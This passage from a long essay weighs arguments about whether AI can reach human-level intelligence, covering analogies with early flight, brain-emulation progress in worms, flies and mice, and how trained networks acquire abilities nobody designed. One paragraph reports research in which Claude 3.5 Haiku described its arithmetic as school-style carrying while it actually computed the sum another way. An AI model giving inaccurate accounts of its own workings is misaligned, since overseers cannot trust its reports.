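The joke works because planes transformed war and travel without doing any of these things. It is a good answer to people who dismiss AI over any human ability it lacks, but it is less fair to people who name an ability that the work requires. Nobody needs a plane to throw goats as an eagle does, but a hospital might have to keep its nurses if a machine could do only nine-tenths of their work. In 1901 a sceptic might have complained that gliders could not keep their balance as a buzzard does. This would have sounded like one of the satire's complaints, but it was the most important objection to the flying machines of the day. It differs from the complaint about goats because it meets both of Kokotajlo's conditions: an aeroplane had to keep its balance, and nobody could be sure how soon an inventor would find out how.

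### Choosing the analogy

People also remind Brooks that Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, dismissed heavier-than-air flight less than a decade before the Wrights flew. The Wrights recalled that the public of 1900 classed believers in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion. Landgrebe and Smith make the same comparison with AGI. Such stories prove that confident sceptics can be wrong, but the public was right to be equally scornful of people who were trying to build perpetual motion machines.

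Brooks thinks Kelvin overlooked the problem of control. He doubts that AI lacks only one discovery of this kind, and guesses that "at least a hundred such things" are missing. He does not say how he arrived at a hundred. AI may also need far fewer discoveries than it has missing abilities, because training can give one network several abilities at once.

In another essay, Brooks draws a different analogy from the history of flight. He compares AI research after 1956 to flight in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to powered flight. He compares human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no aeroplane will ever reach, however much engineers improve it, because a propeller needs air. He admits that he held the belief first and then found an analogy to fit it.

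The same is probably true of many people who prefer the comparison with birds. They could also mention submarines, which are larger than fish and can carry more. A sceptic could mention bacteria, which build copies of themselves from simple chemicals, something no factory can do. Without the survey Kokotajlo asked for, nobody knows which outcome is more common.

Scaling up has worked better in AI than it did in early flight. As boys, the Wrights built bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the larger ones flew worse. Langley's small models flew, but his full-sized version broke. Neural networks, by contrast, have generally become more capable as engineers made them larger. This is direct evidence about AI, so its strength doesn't depend on the analogy with flight.

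### A stopwatch for intelligence

The Wrights had to define success in flight with some care. They claimed the first flight in which a machine carrying a man rose by its own power, flew forward on a level course without slowing down, and landed without being wrecked. These conditions exclude gliders and machines that only hopped or crashed. When the brothers began making flights of several minutes near Dayton, Ohio, local reporters took little interest because they did not see how these differed from the longer flights airships had already made.

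But once people agreed on the conditions, anyone with a stopwatch and a tape measure could check whether a machine met them. The longest flight of December 1903 lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. By 1908 the United States government wanted a machine that could carry two men at 40 miles an hour, with enough fuel for 125 miles. Nobody needed a theory of flight to tell whether the Wrights had delivered such a machine.

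Brooks thinks that general intelligence has no simple measure of this kind. He proposes two tests, one in which a robot looks after an ageing person at home for ten or twenty years, and one in which a program plans a hospital's dialysis ward as though nobody had ever built one. He says people would have to challenge and evaluate these systems for many years to find out whether they were any good. The Turing test avoids the long wait, but Hayes and Ford object that its result depends on how clever the judge is, and that it cannot measure partial progress.

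The difference matters because the Wrights learned much from quick failures. A glide lasted less than a minute and usually showed whether a change had helped. The planner of a dialysis ward might not discover for years that patients found the ward frightening. With such tasks, engineers may not even understand the test, which was the one thing the Montgolfiers did understand.

But a forecaster who lists separate tasks, as in the answer to Kelly, does not need a single test of intelligence. Aviation has separate records for speed, height and distance, and we can tell that aeroplanes have improved without combining them into one score. Some intellectual tasks, such as winning a chess game or proving a theorem, have a clear standard of success. For others, such as looking after an old man well, people would have to judge a machine as they judge a human carer, slowly and with some disagreement.

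## How far brains have been copied

Some neuroscientists are trying to copy brains roughly cell by cell, and Chalmers's argument from emulation depends on their eventual success. By December 2026 they had mapped the complete wiring of a worm and a fruit fly, and about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Nobody had built a model that does everything the living animal does for any of these animals, even the worm.

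### From a living brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that to emulate a brain, researchers must first record its neurons at work in the living animal, so that they can later check the model against the recordings. To watch many neurons at once, they usually give the cells a protein that glows when a cell is active. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best figures are about 80 per cent of the brain in a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in a worm. In many neurons the glow also changes too slowly to show individual pulses.

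Researchers preserve the brain in chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so they can't go back to make measurements they missed. The images show where the synapses are, but little about the molecules that help to determine how strong each one is. Images of a mouse brain would fill about a million one-terabyte disks, and images of a human brain at least two thousand times as many.

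Next, software traces each fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, because one wrong join can turn two neurons into one. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault puts the human work behind the first version of a complete fly-brain map at 33 person-years (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026).

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but, as Mineault points out, not the exact strength of a synapse, the delay before it acts or the electrical properties of the neurons. Researchers have to guess these values, borrow them from other experiments or adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings. But several different sets of values may fit equally well. To choose between them, researchers would have to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the others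 respond.

Most models of whole brains use a very simple cell, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is one number, which represents the cell's voltage. Each incoming pulse raises or lowers the voltage, which drifts back towards its resting value between pulses. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and the voltage resets. The model leaves out almost everything else about the cell, including its shape and most of its chemistry.

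Finally, the researchers compare the model with the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, and "emulation" for one that produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate her style well, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation would remember the event or report that it could not. Researchers have not agreed on tests that would tell the two apart in an animal.

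### The worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after spending fifteen years tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. They pieced the map together from several worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

Forty years later, the map still has not led to an emulation. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found part of the reason. They used light to switch on individual neurons and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals did not travel as models based on the anatomy predicted. Tests on mutant worms showed that some signals travel outside the synapses, so a wiring map cannot show them. Small signalling proteins called neuropeptides can carry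 such signals. The worm makes more than 300 of them, some acting within seconds and others over hours.

Modellers have reproduced parts of the worm's behaviour. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, although its body sends no signals back to its neurons. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, responds to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. A real worm also learns which smells mean food, widens its search when the food runs out, and sleeps, and no model does all of this.

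An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 repeats a common complaint that if there is still no convincing digital worm, no one can hope to copy something bigger. Attempts to copy the worm do show that a complete wiring map is not enough, but the worm is harder to copy than its size suggests. Only a few of its neurons seem to fire pulses, so the standard model neuron suits it badly, and its body bends so much that researchers easily lose track of which cell is which. Few people have also tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

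### The fruit fly

A fruit fly has about five hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but attempts to simulate the fly have recently gone better. In 2024 a consortium published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Two maps that include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, followed in 2026. *Nature* published the map of a female in June, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. The map of a male, with more than 166,000 neurons, came out in September, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system and developers are using it* (2026). The nerve cord contains the neurons that drive the legs, so mapping it lets a modeller connect the brain to a simulated body.

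Philip Shiu and colleagues had already simulated the fly brain from the 2024 map, as a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They gave every neuron the same properties and set each connection's strength by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant, which they found by trial and error. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

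Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from the female's map, kept Shiu's settings and placed the network in a simulated body. Smells and approaching objects set how fast the sensory neurons fired, and the firing of the leg neurons moved the legs. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random input, searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls. They reached 95 per cent of them.

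The team then rewired the network, giving each neuron different partners but keeping its number of connections and its mix of excitatory and inhibitory ones. The rewired flies reached only 18 per cent, and a random walk at the same speed reached about 7 per cent. When the team replayed the original flies' leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2 per cent. So the original flies found the odours because of their particular wiring and what they sensed on the way. This is good evidence that copying a brain's connections can reproduce a useful ability, even when the copy leaves out most of what is known about neurons.

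Minnick and colleagues tested the copy on 15 pathways whose role in living flies was already known, and seven met the standard they had set in advance. The pathway for an emergency take-off failed because it relies partly on a gap junction, which the wiring data did not include. It worked once the team added a substitute by hand. In the model, a smell activated 68 per cent of the cells that encode odours, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. To get a realistic figure, the team had to weaken one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength. Stronger signals to the legs on one side could also steer the model away from that side, whereas a living fly would turn towards it. The walking itself came from a fixed rule that converted the neurons' firing into steps.

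In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted attention with a virtual fly that ran on more than 125,000 simulated neurons. The company's co-founder presented the fly as a complete brain emulation in a body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called it "very much a work-in-progress". After the male fly's map came out in September, people posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." He concluded that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained so heavily on one song that it hardly used visual input.

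Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how misleading such videos can be. They linked the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. They then trained a separate neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked realistically. The trained network had learned to produce a fly's walk from signals that had nothing to do with flies, so the walking was no evidence that the worm's brain had been copied correctly.

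Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem because they trained nothing and compared the real wiring with a shuffled version. A group at the Janelia research campus is adding more of the body instead. The journalist Xu Yue (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that the group connected each of a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a set of neurons that adjust the gait became active in much the same pattern as in living flies. Activating those neurons artificially also made the virtual fly turn.

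### Mice and people

The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse's brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which the MICrONS project published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Neuroscientists have also imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons had been fully corrected.

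Newspapers sometimes report on simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. These simulations are useful tests of whether computers can handle a network of that size, but they don't copy a brain. Their neurons are very simple, and their wiring is made up because nobody has a human connectome, a complete map of the brain's connections.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping the 70 million neurons of a whole mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the map by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 a neuron. Prices are falling, though. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has brought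 the cost of corrections close to that of imaging.

Recording a mammal's brain may prove harder than mapping it. Researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain, but they have to record active neurons deep inside living tissue. Present methods can follow about a million of a mouse's neurons at once, or roughly 1 per cent. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how structure determines function, and then use those rules to fill in what nobody can record in a mouse or a person. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now think a human emulation is "a matter of when, not if", and probably a few decades away. One of the report's authors works at the institute, so this view partly reflects the optimism of people who have chosen to work on the problem.

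### The promise of a human brain in ten years

The neuroscientist Henry Markram was far more optimistic. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland to build a detailed simulation of a rodent's brain. In 2009 he said that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years", as Horgan recalled in his Scientific American article. He also accused Dharmendra Modha, who had built IBM's simpler, cat-sized simulation, of "mass deception" and said the simulation did not even approach the complexity of an ant's brain.

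Markram planned to build a simulation with as much biological detail as he could and let the brain's behaviour emerge from it, without waiting for a theory of how brains think. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with related goals and roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade. In 2015 Markram's team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, roughly a three-millionth of the number in a human brain. His deadline passed in 2019 and the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, both without a simulated human brain.

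The website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 gives the defenders' view that the work produced useful tools and data, although several original goals proved harder to reach than expected. They also say conditions have improved a great deal since 2005, because researchers now have complete insect connectomes and much richer recordings.

Markram was wrong about the date. He may have failed because he lacked a theory of the brain, but he also lacked a map of its wiring. Nobody had traced the wiring of a rat's cortex, so his team used software to infer plausible connections from samples. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when someone copies a brain accurately without understanding it. The fruit fly is a better test because its wiring is known, and copying it has partly worked. Horgan's comparison with palm-frond planes fits the simulations of 2009 much better than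 it fits Minnick's fly, which can find its way to a smell.

### Whether silicon is too slow

Kelly claims that only something like living tissue could think much as we do in real time. He bases this on his reading of computational universality, that all computation is equivalent "given infinite tape [memory] and time", which no real computer has.

This reading contains a few mistakes. He dates the principle to 1950, but Church and Turing published it in 1936. The principle is about general-purpose machines, not all computation, since adding two numbers is not the same as playing chess. Such a machine does not need infinite memory or time, because every computation that finishes uses a finite amount of both. Turing gave his machine an endless tape so that it would never run out of memory.

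Kelly is right that universality guarantees nothing about speed, but for the same reason it can't show that silicon is too slow. A modern phone can run games written for a 1980s console at their original speed, even though its chips are different, because it performs each step much faster. Whether a computer can keep up with a brain depends on how many steps the imitation needs and how many the computer can do per second.

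Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 million to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron. The table uses the lower figures for *point neurons*, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire kind, which have a single voltage. It uses the higher figures for *five-compartment neurons*, which have five sections with separate voltages and so capture some of the processing in a real neuron's branches. It assumes that each of a person's 86 billion neurons needs as much as a mouse's, though human neurons may well need more.

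| For a whole human brain in real time | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 26 quadrillion | 344 quadrillion |
| Memory | 1,290 terabytes | 2,580 terabytes |
| Chips needed for the arithmetic | about 260 | about 3,440 |
| Chips needed for the memory | about 4,500 | about 9,000 |

The last two rows assume a chip that does 100 trillion operations a second and has 288 gigabytes of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip has that much memory and can reach that speed. Memory is the tighter limit at both levels. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips, far more than the nine thousand needed here.

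At these levels of detail, raw speed is not what prevents anyone from running a human brain on silicon. The calculation leaves out the time the chips would take to send pulses to one another, which Zanichelli and colleagues did not estimate because it depends on wiring that nobody has mapped. These delays could slow the emulation badly. Following individual molecules would also take vastly more computing power, and if an emulation had to do that, Kelly might be right about any computer that people could afford. The quadrillion operations a second that Horgan complained about is about a twenty-sixth of the lower figure here, which supports his point that the estimates depend on what the modeller counts.

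Kelly's argument about cost holds up better. At $100 a neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The 4,500 chips for the simpler version would each use more than a kilowatt, so together they would need at least 4.5 megawatts, while a brain uses about twenty watts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost $450 an hour, which is more than most surgeons earn. Kelly's comparison with making a human in nine months is not quite fair, because a newborn has none of a surgeon's skills, and anyone who had emulated a surgeon could make more copies without paying for the map again. Computing and mapping are also getting cheaper, but for now emulation would be a very expensive way to get one more ordinary worker.

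Inefficiency is an objection only to emulating the brain. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay answering Kelly, accepts that imitating a human brain in every detail would probably be inefficient, but points out that a superhuman AI need not think like a human.

### Deciding what to leave out

Every model of a brain leaves something out, so the modeller has to decide which details do not matter. In an exchange in January 2011, the writer Timothy B. Lee argued that brains differ fundamentally from computers in this respect. An engineer can copy a computer exactly because its designers wrote down which details matter. Nobody has done that for the brain, so a modeller has to guess, and Lee thought small errors in modelling each neuron would grow into large ones, as they do in a weather forecast.

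The economist Robin Hanson replied, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, that evolution had in effect designed the brain to process signals. A system that does this reliably has to protect its signals from everything else going on inside it. The weather was not designed to process signals, so it lacks this protection. Hanson therefore thought modellers would need only a decent model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. He noted that 200,000 people were already using artificial ears that do not reproduce the whole biology of an ear. People also keep functioning after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug, so their brains must tolerate considerable interference. Hanson was interested in emulations that could do people's jobs, which would not need to be exact copies of anyone.

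In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011), Lee answered that Hanson had conceded that modellers must understand the brain in some detail. He added that knowing the parts does not always make the whole predictable. His example was how a protein folds into its final shape, which biologists believed no computer could work out in general. Since 2020, however, the program AlphaFold has accurately predicted the shapes of a great many proteins. It uses a neural network trained on known shapes rather than simulating every atom, so its success is more encouraging for people who want to bypass a natural process than for those who want to copy it.

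Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised more detailed doubts in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He agrees with Hanson that people should map a human connectome, and he thinks emulation is possible, but he expects it to work only if researchers find out what the parts of the brain are for. One of his examples is the group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in bursts every few minutes while a mother breastfeeds. These neurons burst at the same time although no synapses or electrical junctions link them. Researchers knew what behaviour they wanted to explain and could reach the cells unusually easily, yet they needed decades to build a model that produced the bursts. The explanation involved chemicals that the neurons release from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

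Neurons are also hard to model because their behaviour may depend on events hours earlier. An animal that falls ill a few hours after trying a new food will learn to avoid it, and the neurons involved seem to keep a chemical trace of the taste for up to eight hours. Someone who tested those neurons in a dish and looked only at the previous few seconds would find their behaviour baffling. Byrnes suspects that the brain is full of such oddities. A modeller who did not know what a circuit was for would see that the simulation had gone wrong, but would not know which of its many omissions was responsible.

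The fly gives some support to both views. Hanson could point out that one crude model neuron, used 172,433 times, was enough to find an odour. Byrnes could point out that it was not enough for the smell circuit to work normally. Minnick and colleagues noticed that fault because other scientists had measured how many cells respond to a smell in living flies, and they knew what the missing gap junction was because others had studied the fly's escape. Two cells in their model excite the smell neurons instead of inhibiting them, because software misidentified the chemical those cells release. Only someone who knew what the cells do in a real fly could have spotted this error.

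Copying a brain therefore seems to require much more than a scan but less than a theory of intelligence. Minnick and colleagues did not know the general principles that make a system intelligent, but they did need to understand much about how a fly's neurons behave, and they needed a test for each circuit. Both would be harder to get for a human brain, because nobody can switch a healthy person's neurons on and off one at a time to see what each one does. Hanson can reply that his prediction allows plenty of time, since he expected people to understand individual brain cells in great detail "within a millennium at the most".

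Byrnes is pessimistic about copying brains but more optimistic about reproducing what they do. His *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* discusses a circuit of about thirty neurons that produces a rhythm in the stomach of a lobster or crab. Scientists have had its wiring diagram for decades and still cannot fully explain how it works, but a programmer can produce a steady rhythm with one line of code. Byrnes thinks the same is true of much of the brain, because what a circuit does for the animal has to be simpler than the cells that do it. If he is right, engineers could give a machine many of the brain's useful abilities long before anyone copies the brain of a worm.

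## Whether training can produce abilities that nobody understands

Byrnes thinks engineers could reproduce what a brain circuit does without knowing how the circuit works, as long as somebody writes a program that does the same job. Training a network doesn't require even that, since nobody writes the method the finished network uses, and often nobody knows what it is.

### Learning a taxi tariff from receipts

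Suppose an engineer wants to predict taxi fares in a city where drivers charge $2 a kilometre plus 50 cents a minute. She doesn't know these rates, but she has some receipts. Her network has one unit with two connections. The unit multiplies the distance by one connection strength and the time by the other, then adds the results to get a fare. Both strengths start at 1.

1. The network makes a guess. The first receipt is for 4 kilometres and 6 minutes, so the guess is 4 × 1 + 6 × 1, or $10.
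2. The procedure scores the guess. The driver charged $11, so the guess is $1 too low.
3. The procedure adjusts each strength. It multiplies the error by the input that came through the connection, and then by a small number, here 0.01, to keep the steps short. The distance strength rises by 0.01 × 1 × 4, to 1.04. The time strength rises by 0.01 × 1 × 6, to 1.06. For the same trip, the network would now guess $10.52.
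4. The procedure repeats these steps with the next receipt, for 2 kilometres, 10 minutes and $9. The network guesses $12.68, which is $3.68 too high. The distance strength falls to about 0.97 and the time strength to about 0.69.

The first correction moved the time strength away from the true rate of 0.50. One receipt isn't enough to tell which strength caused an error, but a second receipt with a different mix of distance and time helps to separate them. After sixty rounds with these two receipts, the strengths are about 1.99 and 0.50, within a cent of the tariff.

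The engineer had to know how to measure an error and adjust the strengths, and she had to guess that distance and time were what mattered. She did not need to know the tariff, although in a network this small she can read it off afterwards.

Larger networks have layers of units between the input and the output, and nobody decides what these middle units will do. For example, suppose a stair light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. A single unit that adds its inputs cannot learn this rule. If either switch alone raises the total enough to turn the light on, both together will raise it further. A middle unit solves this problem if it responds only when both switches are up and has a strong negative connection to the output. Training can produce such a unit even if the engineer never thought of it.

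For a long time nobody knew how to train the middle layers. The data scientist Čevora (2019) recounts in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out the limits of single-layer networks in 1969 and wrongly supposed that all networks shared them, which nearly halted research for almost two decades. In the 1980s David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and others showed that backpropagation could train these layers. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the network, calculating how much a small change in the strength of each connection would alter the error.

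### How natural selection differs from training

Natural selection also makes changes and keeps what scores well. The changes are random mutations, and the score is the number of surviving offspring. Natural selection produced the human brain without understanding anything, but it was extremely slow, partly because the score contains little information. When a lion catches a gazelle, the death doesn't show which of the gazelle's thousands of genes was at fault.

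Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every connection. In a network with a billion connections, an engineer who tested them one at a time would need a billion runs to get the same information. Backpropagation gets it with roughly the computation of two extra runs. This makes training much closer to the thief's lock with clicking dials than to the silent one. The main difference is that the right setting for one connection depends on all the others, so training has to keep readjusting them.

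Natural selection shows that an ability can be much broader than the test that produced it. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people build nuclear reactors with much the same genes that let their ancestors chip handaxes. Natural selection never favoured people for being good at reactor design. People could not have learned to build reactors if each human skill had needed its own specialised brain area, as a bee's brain is specialised for hives. The example doesn't prove that training an AI to predict text, or to do well on any other particular score, will have the same effect.

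### Simple jobs and baffling circuits

One of Byrnes's examples in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is a circuit that Adrian Thompson described in 1996. Thompson used artificial evolution to arrange the logic gates on a chip so that they could tell a low tone from a high one. The winning circuit had only 37 gates, which seemed too few for the job. It depended on quirks of the chip. Some transistors were not working as on-off switches, and parts of the circuit affected one another through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. The same arrangement behaved differently on another chip of the same model.

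Byrnes thinks a good physicist could eventually get at least a rough idea of how Thompson's circuit worked, but that a circuit with 370 gates would be far harder to understand. Yet the circuit's job is easy to understand. An engineer with a few more parts could do it by counting the waves that arrive in a fixed time, and could explain what every part was for. The lobster's stomach circuit also has a simple job, which is to produce a rhythm, even though its neurons can behave very differently from one animal to the next.

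Byrnes gives a reason to expect this pattern throughout the brain. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit is useful, there should be a reason, and a person who knows the reason should be able to write code that brings the same benefit. He is most confident of this for the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning, and less confident for the older parts that control instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, with no neater explanation for why we have it. He therefore expects it to be easier to discover the main principles of human intelligence than to fully explain a worm with a hundred neurons. Researchers know what human intelligence is supposed to achieve, but any detail of the worm might be an accident or an adaptation to something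 that happens once in five generations.

Byrnes offered these ideas as intuitions, and one of his examples is now out of date. He mentioned very short computer programs that nobody could prove would run for ever. In 2024 a group of volunteers settled the question for all the programs of the size he named, so people may be able to understand a system that looks inscrutable once they have better tools.

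A more serious difficulty is that a job can be easy to describe and still very hard to program. Čevora observes that the rules of chess fit on one sheet of paper, but that nobody could write rules for recognising a chess piece of any style, from any angle and in any light. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for such tasks and mostly failed. Networks can now do them because training found a method. Byrnes can reply that the learning procedure is the simple part of the neocortex, so engineers should write that. This seems right, and the procedure can then learn to recognise the chess pieces.

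### Grown machines

Yudkowsky and Soares say AI advanced because companies found ways to grow AIs, after years of failed attempts to understand intelligence. They contrast ChatGPT with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand and can explain every piece of its code. Nobody chose the connection strengths in ChatGPT, and knowing the network's general layout does not reveal what any of them is for. There may be no short explanation of how ChatGPT works, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places.

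Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody understands these abilities because of the kind of machine that has them, not because of the nature of intelligence. Chemists understand fire, even though no two logs burn exactly alike and nobody can predict which ember will fly off first. Yudkowsky and Soares compare present-day AI to alchemy and think a science of intelligence comparable to chemistry is possible.

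A critic may find this an evasion. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how intelligence works, yet they predict that people will soon grow machines more intelligent than humans. They give little attention to what AI systems do. If a network only finds correlations in data, the critic says, nothing suggests that it will ever have an original idea. The critic also sees no mystery in the network, because people wrote the program.

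The critic is right that not understanding neural networks is no reason to expect smarter ones. That expectation has to be based on what networks have done so far. But the critic is wrong to say that whoever writes the program knows what the network does. In the taxi example, the engineer wrote every line of her program, but none of those lines contains the figure of $2 a kilometre.

The phrase "finding correlations" is also too vague to set a limit on what training can produce. It could describe a program that counts which words tend to follow which. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that a program like this cannot add numbers of arbitrary length, because it looks only at a fixed number of preceding words. The phrase could equally describe a network that has learned a general method of addition from examples. Researchers can sometimes look inside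 a network to check whether it has learned such a method.

### What researchers have found inside networks

Researchers have worked out how some very small networks operate. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined one they had trained to add hours on a 113-hour clock, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. The network saw fewer than a third of the 12,769 possible sums in training but learned to answer the rest too, which it could not have done by memorizing answers. They found that it represented numbers as angles and combined them using formulas from trigonometry. Nobody had chosen this method, and few people would think of adding that way.

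Large language models are much harder to explain. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of pathways estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's account of its own method is therefore unreliable. The researchers got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt took hours of work.

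Researchers can at least observe and alter every number in an artificial network, which nobody can do in a brain, and many hope this access will be enough to explain how the network works. *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering*, a summary by the cognitive scientist Federico Adolfi of work with several colleagues, treats the search for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour as a computing problem. It reports proofs that this search can take an impossibly long time even with complete access. The proofs concern the hardest cases, and Nanda's network was not one of them. Nobody knows how hard the search will be in the largest language models.

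### Borrowed from the brain, or found independently

The basic design of neural networks came from neuroscience, and two later improvements also seem to resemble how brains process images. One is using many layers, which lets a network detect edges first and then the objects those edges belong to. The other is convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter across a whole image, so it has far fewer connection strengths to learn.

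Other advances have little or no basis in biology. Backpropagation comes from calculus, and Čevora notes that nobody has convincingly shown it happening in a brain. One technique for training deep networks starts with each layer passing on its input unchanged, which has no obvious counterpart in living tissue. Artificial units commonly pass on any positive sum, however large, whereas a real neuron that fires too much gets tired or dies. By 2019, projects that used more realistic neurons had given AI no advantage. Čevora concludes that the main advances were in how engineers train networks, much more than in what the networks are made of.

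He also doubts that the missing biology limits what networks can do. Unlike standard artificial units, some neurons respond to the timing of pulses. But three units can represent a pattern over three moments by taking one moment each, so the network needs more units, not a new kind. With enough units, a network can approximate practically any relation between inputs and outputs. Polynomials can do this too, and they don't resemble brains. Networks became popular because engineers found them easier to train. This supports Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that resemblance to a brain is no reason to expect success.

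Networks sometimes end up working like brains anyway. Rumelhart and Jay McClelland found that an early network guessed the hidden parts of half-covered words much as people do. Later researchers found that the layers of an image network matched successive stages of human vision. Čevora is unimpressed by this match and attributes it to the network's design, because engineers had built the network to recognise patterns in stages, and neuroscientists already knew that the brain does so.

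He is probably right about the stages, but design does not explain everything. Engineers do not choose the filters in an image network's first layer, yet training usually produces filters that respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in a cat's visual cortex do. This is likely because edges are useful for describing the visible world, for biological and artificial systems alike.

Networks and people see differently in other respects. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed image networks a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. People mostly called it a cat, while the networks tended to call it an elephant. When the researchers trained a network on pictures with misleading textures, it relied more on shape. Networks therefore use whatever improves their score on the examples they get, which is only sometimes what a brain uses.

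### A proof that learning to be human is too hard

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a much more formal objection. These cognitive scientists and computer scientists accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore think like a human in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can produce such a machine by learning from data, because the task is *intractable*.

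A problem is intractable if the work it requires grows too fast as the problem gets bigger. Suppose one method takes n² steps for a problem of size n, and another takes 2ⁿ steps. When n is 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second finishes the first method in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but needs about 40 trillion years for the second.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, without errors or bias, and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her memory is limited, so her program must not exceed a certain size. She has to find a program A that satisfies this condition:

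probability that A's response is human-like ≥ chance + ε(n)

Here n measures how complex the situations are, and ε(n) is the margin by which Dr. Ingenia must beat chance. If a situation has 1,000 possible responses and people might give any of 10, a random choice is human-like 1 per cent of the time, and she has to do only slightly better. The margin can shrink as n grows, provided it shrinks no faster than some fixed power such as 1/n². She can also fail on most attempts, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than such a power.

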